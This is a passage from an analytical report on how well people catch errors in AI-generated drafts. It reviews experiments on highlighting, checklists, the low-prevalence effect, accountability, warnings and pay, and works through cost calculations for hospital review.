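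The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT measured both errors and time in people doing their usual kind of work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the experiment, and Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports 140 participants. All were Accenture research staff, who had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts that produced it, and they could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

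One group saw the text with full highlighting. Purple marked words that matched the prompt and reference sources, orange marked statements that might be untrue, and a blue passage underneath showed material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A second group saw only the orange and blue, and a third saw no highlighting.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions only | Full highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
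| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than the other groups, 31% more in the first task and 10% more in the second. The article does not give the underlying miss rates, so 31% more could mean 13% instead of 10%, or 65% instead of 50%.

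The purple marks seem to have added a good deal of time without helping people catch more errors, perhaps because people stopped to read about text that was already right. The version without them may also have slowed people down. With about 47 people per group, and if individual times varied by 60% of the average, the experiment would have failed to detect a true 20% increase in time about two times in three.

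The orange and blue marks are critiques, so this is indirect evidence about checklists. The marks were probably better than a real tool's marks, because people helped prepare them. The researchers left some of the planted errors unhighlighted, but the article does not report how many of those each group caught, so it is unclear whether the marks drew attention away from the rest of the text. The article also does not report how many true statements people removed.

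Highlighting did not significantly change people's trust in such tools or their willingness to use them. That is a better result than for the forcing steps, which users found more complex. But people who had seen highlighting felt no more aware of what errors to look for than people who hadn't.

### The yield of a list as the AI improves

A checklist takes about as long to complete when the draft is right as when it is wrong, so the time spent per error caught rises as the AI improves. In an invented example, a checklist adds one minute to the review of each of 1,000 drafts. It raises the hit rate from 30% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The starting hit rate is close to that of the doctors in Biro's study. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that these doctors caught missing content about as often as wrong content.

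| AI's error rate | Wrong drafts | Extra errors caught | Extra sound drafts flagged | Minutes of checking per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 24 | 17 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 29 | 67 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 30 | 333 |

The checklist is equally good at catching errors in every row, but each catch takes more time when errors are rarer. A hospital willing to spend an hour of a doctor's time to stop one error should use the checklist at a 20% error rate and drop it at 1%. At 5%, stopping an error would take slightly more than the hour. If the errors were likely to kill patients, even the five and a half hours per catch at 1% would be well worth spending.

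### Searching for something that is seldom there

The table assumes that doctors stay equally alert, but people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

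Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their sensitivity did not change detectably. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may overstate the effect.

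Some of this shift is sensible. If a share p of drafts is wrong, a reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should flag a draft when

P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | right) > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold at a 20% error rate is 0.04, so the reviewer should flag almost anything slightly odd. At a 1% error rate it is 0.99, and the reviewer should flag only drafts that look at least as typical of wrong ones as of right ones. A reviewer who flags less as the AI improves may therefore be responding correctly. The danger is that the reviewer will flag less than the relative harms justify, or stop checking the drafts.

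If both hit rates in the example fell by a third at a 1% error rate, the list would catch two extra errors instead of three, and each would take more than eight hours. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than a better list.

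All of this research concerns visual search, and reading a draft may differ. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every image whether they had been right, feedback that doctors seldom get. Without it, the effect reverses in some classification tasks, and people start putting borderline cases in the rare category. As drafts improve and errors become rarer, a doctor might likewise start objecting to harmless phrases.

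Planting extra targets can help people find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Detection in the 250 ordinary trials improved when the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, with short bursts of frequent targets, increased them.

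When Becker's students searched for two different letters, the benefit of planted trials depended on how often those trials contained each letter. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore help doctors catch wrong doses but do little to help them notice missed emergencies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

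Changing the feedback may also help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) ran a field experiment in which people labelled images of blood cells online. Abnormal cells appeared in 20% of the images without known answers, and people missed fewer of them when the practice images, which had known answers, contained a balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells.

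### Rejecting what was right

In the yield example, at a 1% error rate, the list leads doctors to catch three more errors but also to flag 30 more correct drafts. If they introduce an error into one in ten of those drafts while rewriting them, the three new errors cancel the gain. At a 20% error rate, they would introduce about two errors this way and still end up with 58 fewer overall.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of mistake in 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted were wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

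The extra typing made people less willing to object to a figure, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted more wrong figures, which is why the abstract presents the typing as harmful, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though a fuller analysis found no difference.

Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. They did worst on a correct figure, which only 21% accepted. To see why it was correct, they had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A checklist that sent them back to the table would not have helped unless it also explained the rule.

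### Accountability, warnings and pay

A hospital could also leave the AI's output as it is and try to make doctors check it more carefully. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people who were accountable for their performance made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless they were accountable for the results.

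Professionals have responded less to being held accountable. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, though the accountability that some pilots already felt did. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, responsibility for the decision did not increase checking or improve choices. Professionals may already feel answerable for their work, which would leave an experimenter little to add. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that the researcher was present as an authority figure in the earlier studies, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

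Warnings take even less time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to classify pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples. In the first experiment, the warning stated that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it stated only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong.

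| | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (175 people) | 13% | 29% | – |
| Second experiment (198 people) | 17% | 30% | – |
| Third experiment (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The difference in the third experiment was not significant. The second and third experiments used the same warning, so pooling them is reasonable and gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16). The warning probably helps, but people who got it still did far worse than people without AI.

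Another group in the first experiment learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and misclassified 20% of these samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the error rate is better than stressing the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not significant.

The warnings did not noticeably make people reject good advice. On equally difficult samples where the AI was right, warned and unwarned people both made errors about 6% of the time in the second experiment. In the third, warned people made errors 5% of the time and unwarned people 3%. However, the task was easy, and people could see for themselves whether the AI was right. In the hiring experiment, information about system errors led people to check somewhat more but not to make objectively better decisions.

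The evidence on whether pay improves accuracy is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10%, which made no difference to accuracy. The bonus was small, and most people could not expect to win it. Recchia's list group stopped doing worse than the other group once each right answer earned $15, but the instructions changed at the same time. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. Pay may help people who have stopped looking, but it can't help them work out which reporting rule applies.

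### Whether to check only some drafts

If a list takes too long to use on every draft, a hospital could use it only on those where an error is likely or would be serious. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, reports similar advice from the team that ran the Accenture experiment. Accenture asks the owner of each AI project four questions about risk and adds oversight to the riskier projects.

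In the yield example, suppose the hospital can pick out 100 of the 1,000 drafts, and these contain 6 of the 10 errors. Using the list only on those drafts takes 100 minutes instead of 1,000 and catches an average of 1.8 extra errors instead of 3. Each extra error caught therefore takes 56 minutes instead of 333. Errors are also more common in the selected group, at 6% instead of 1%, which should help doctors stay alert.

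But the other 900 drafts still contain four errors, and doctors may assume that a draft without a checklist is safe. If they catch 10% of those errors instead of 30%, they miss 0.8 more, and the net gain falls from 1.8 errors caught to 1.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the same weakness in a simulation of errors in US food-benefit payments. It compared reviewing only the cases that an AI flagged with also giving the unflagged cases an ordinary review. The AI could not detect some kinds of error, so even when it caught all the others, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone, compared with 27 under the combined method. Under the combined method, flagged cases got no second review, so an error remained if the first reviewer failed to correct it. These results come from assumptions about the AI and the reviewers, not from a working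 system.

Using the AI's confidence to choose which drafts to check is risky for a similar reason. If the AI didn't take the kidney result into account, there is no particular reason for its confidence in 1,000 mg to be low. Choosing by stakes relies less on the AI's confidence, because a hospital can decide in advance to check every reply about metformin or every message about a vomiting child with diabetes.

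Likelihood and seriousness both matter, and they can be combined. For any group of drafts, a list is worth its time if

p × g × V > t + (1 − p) × f × r

Here p is the error rate in the group, g is the list's gain in hit rate, and V is the number of minutes worth spending to stop one error. The list takes t minutes per draft and raises the false-alarm rate by f, and each false alarm takes r minutes. With the example's figures and five minutes per false alarm, the list is worth using when more than 6.3% of drafts are wrong if stopping an error is worth an hour, or more than 0.64% if it is worth ten hours. At ten hours per error, the hospital should use the list for the 100 selected drafts and can narrowly justify skipping it for the other 900, where the error rate is 0.44%.

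Hospitals could measure most of these quantities in ordinary use. Their record systems can time each review with and without the checklist. To find out how often reviewers catch rare errors, hospitals could plant errors at a realistic rate and intercept the replies before they reach patients. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. Independent doctors could review a sample of rejected drafts to find out how many were sound and whether the replacements were better.

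The error rate among unselected drafts is the hardest to establish, because nobody is looking for errors in them. The hospital would need independent experts to review a random sample of these drafts in full. If 300 drafts contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which is above the 0.64% threshold. The hospital would need about 470 drafts with no serious error to justify leaving the list out.
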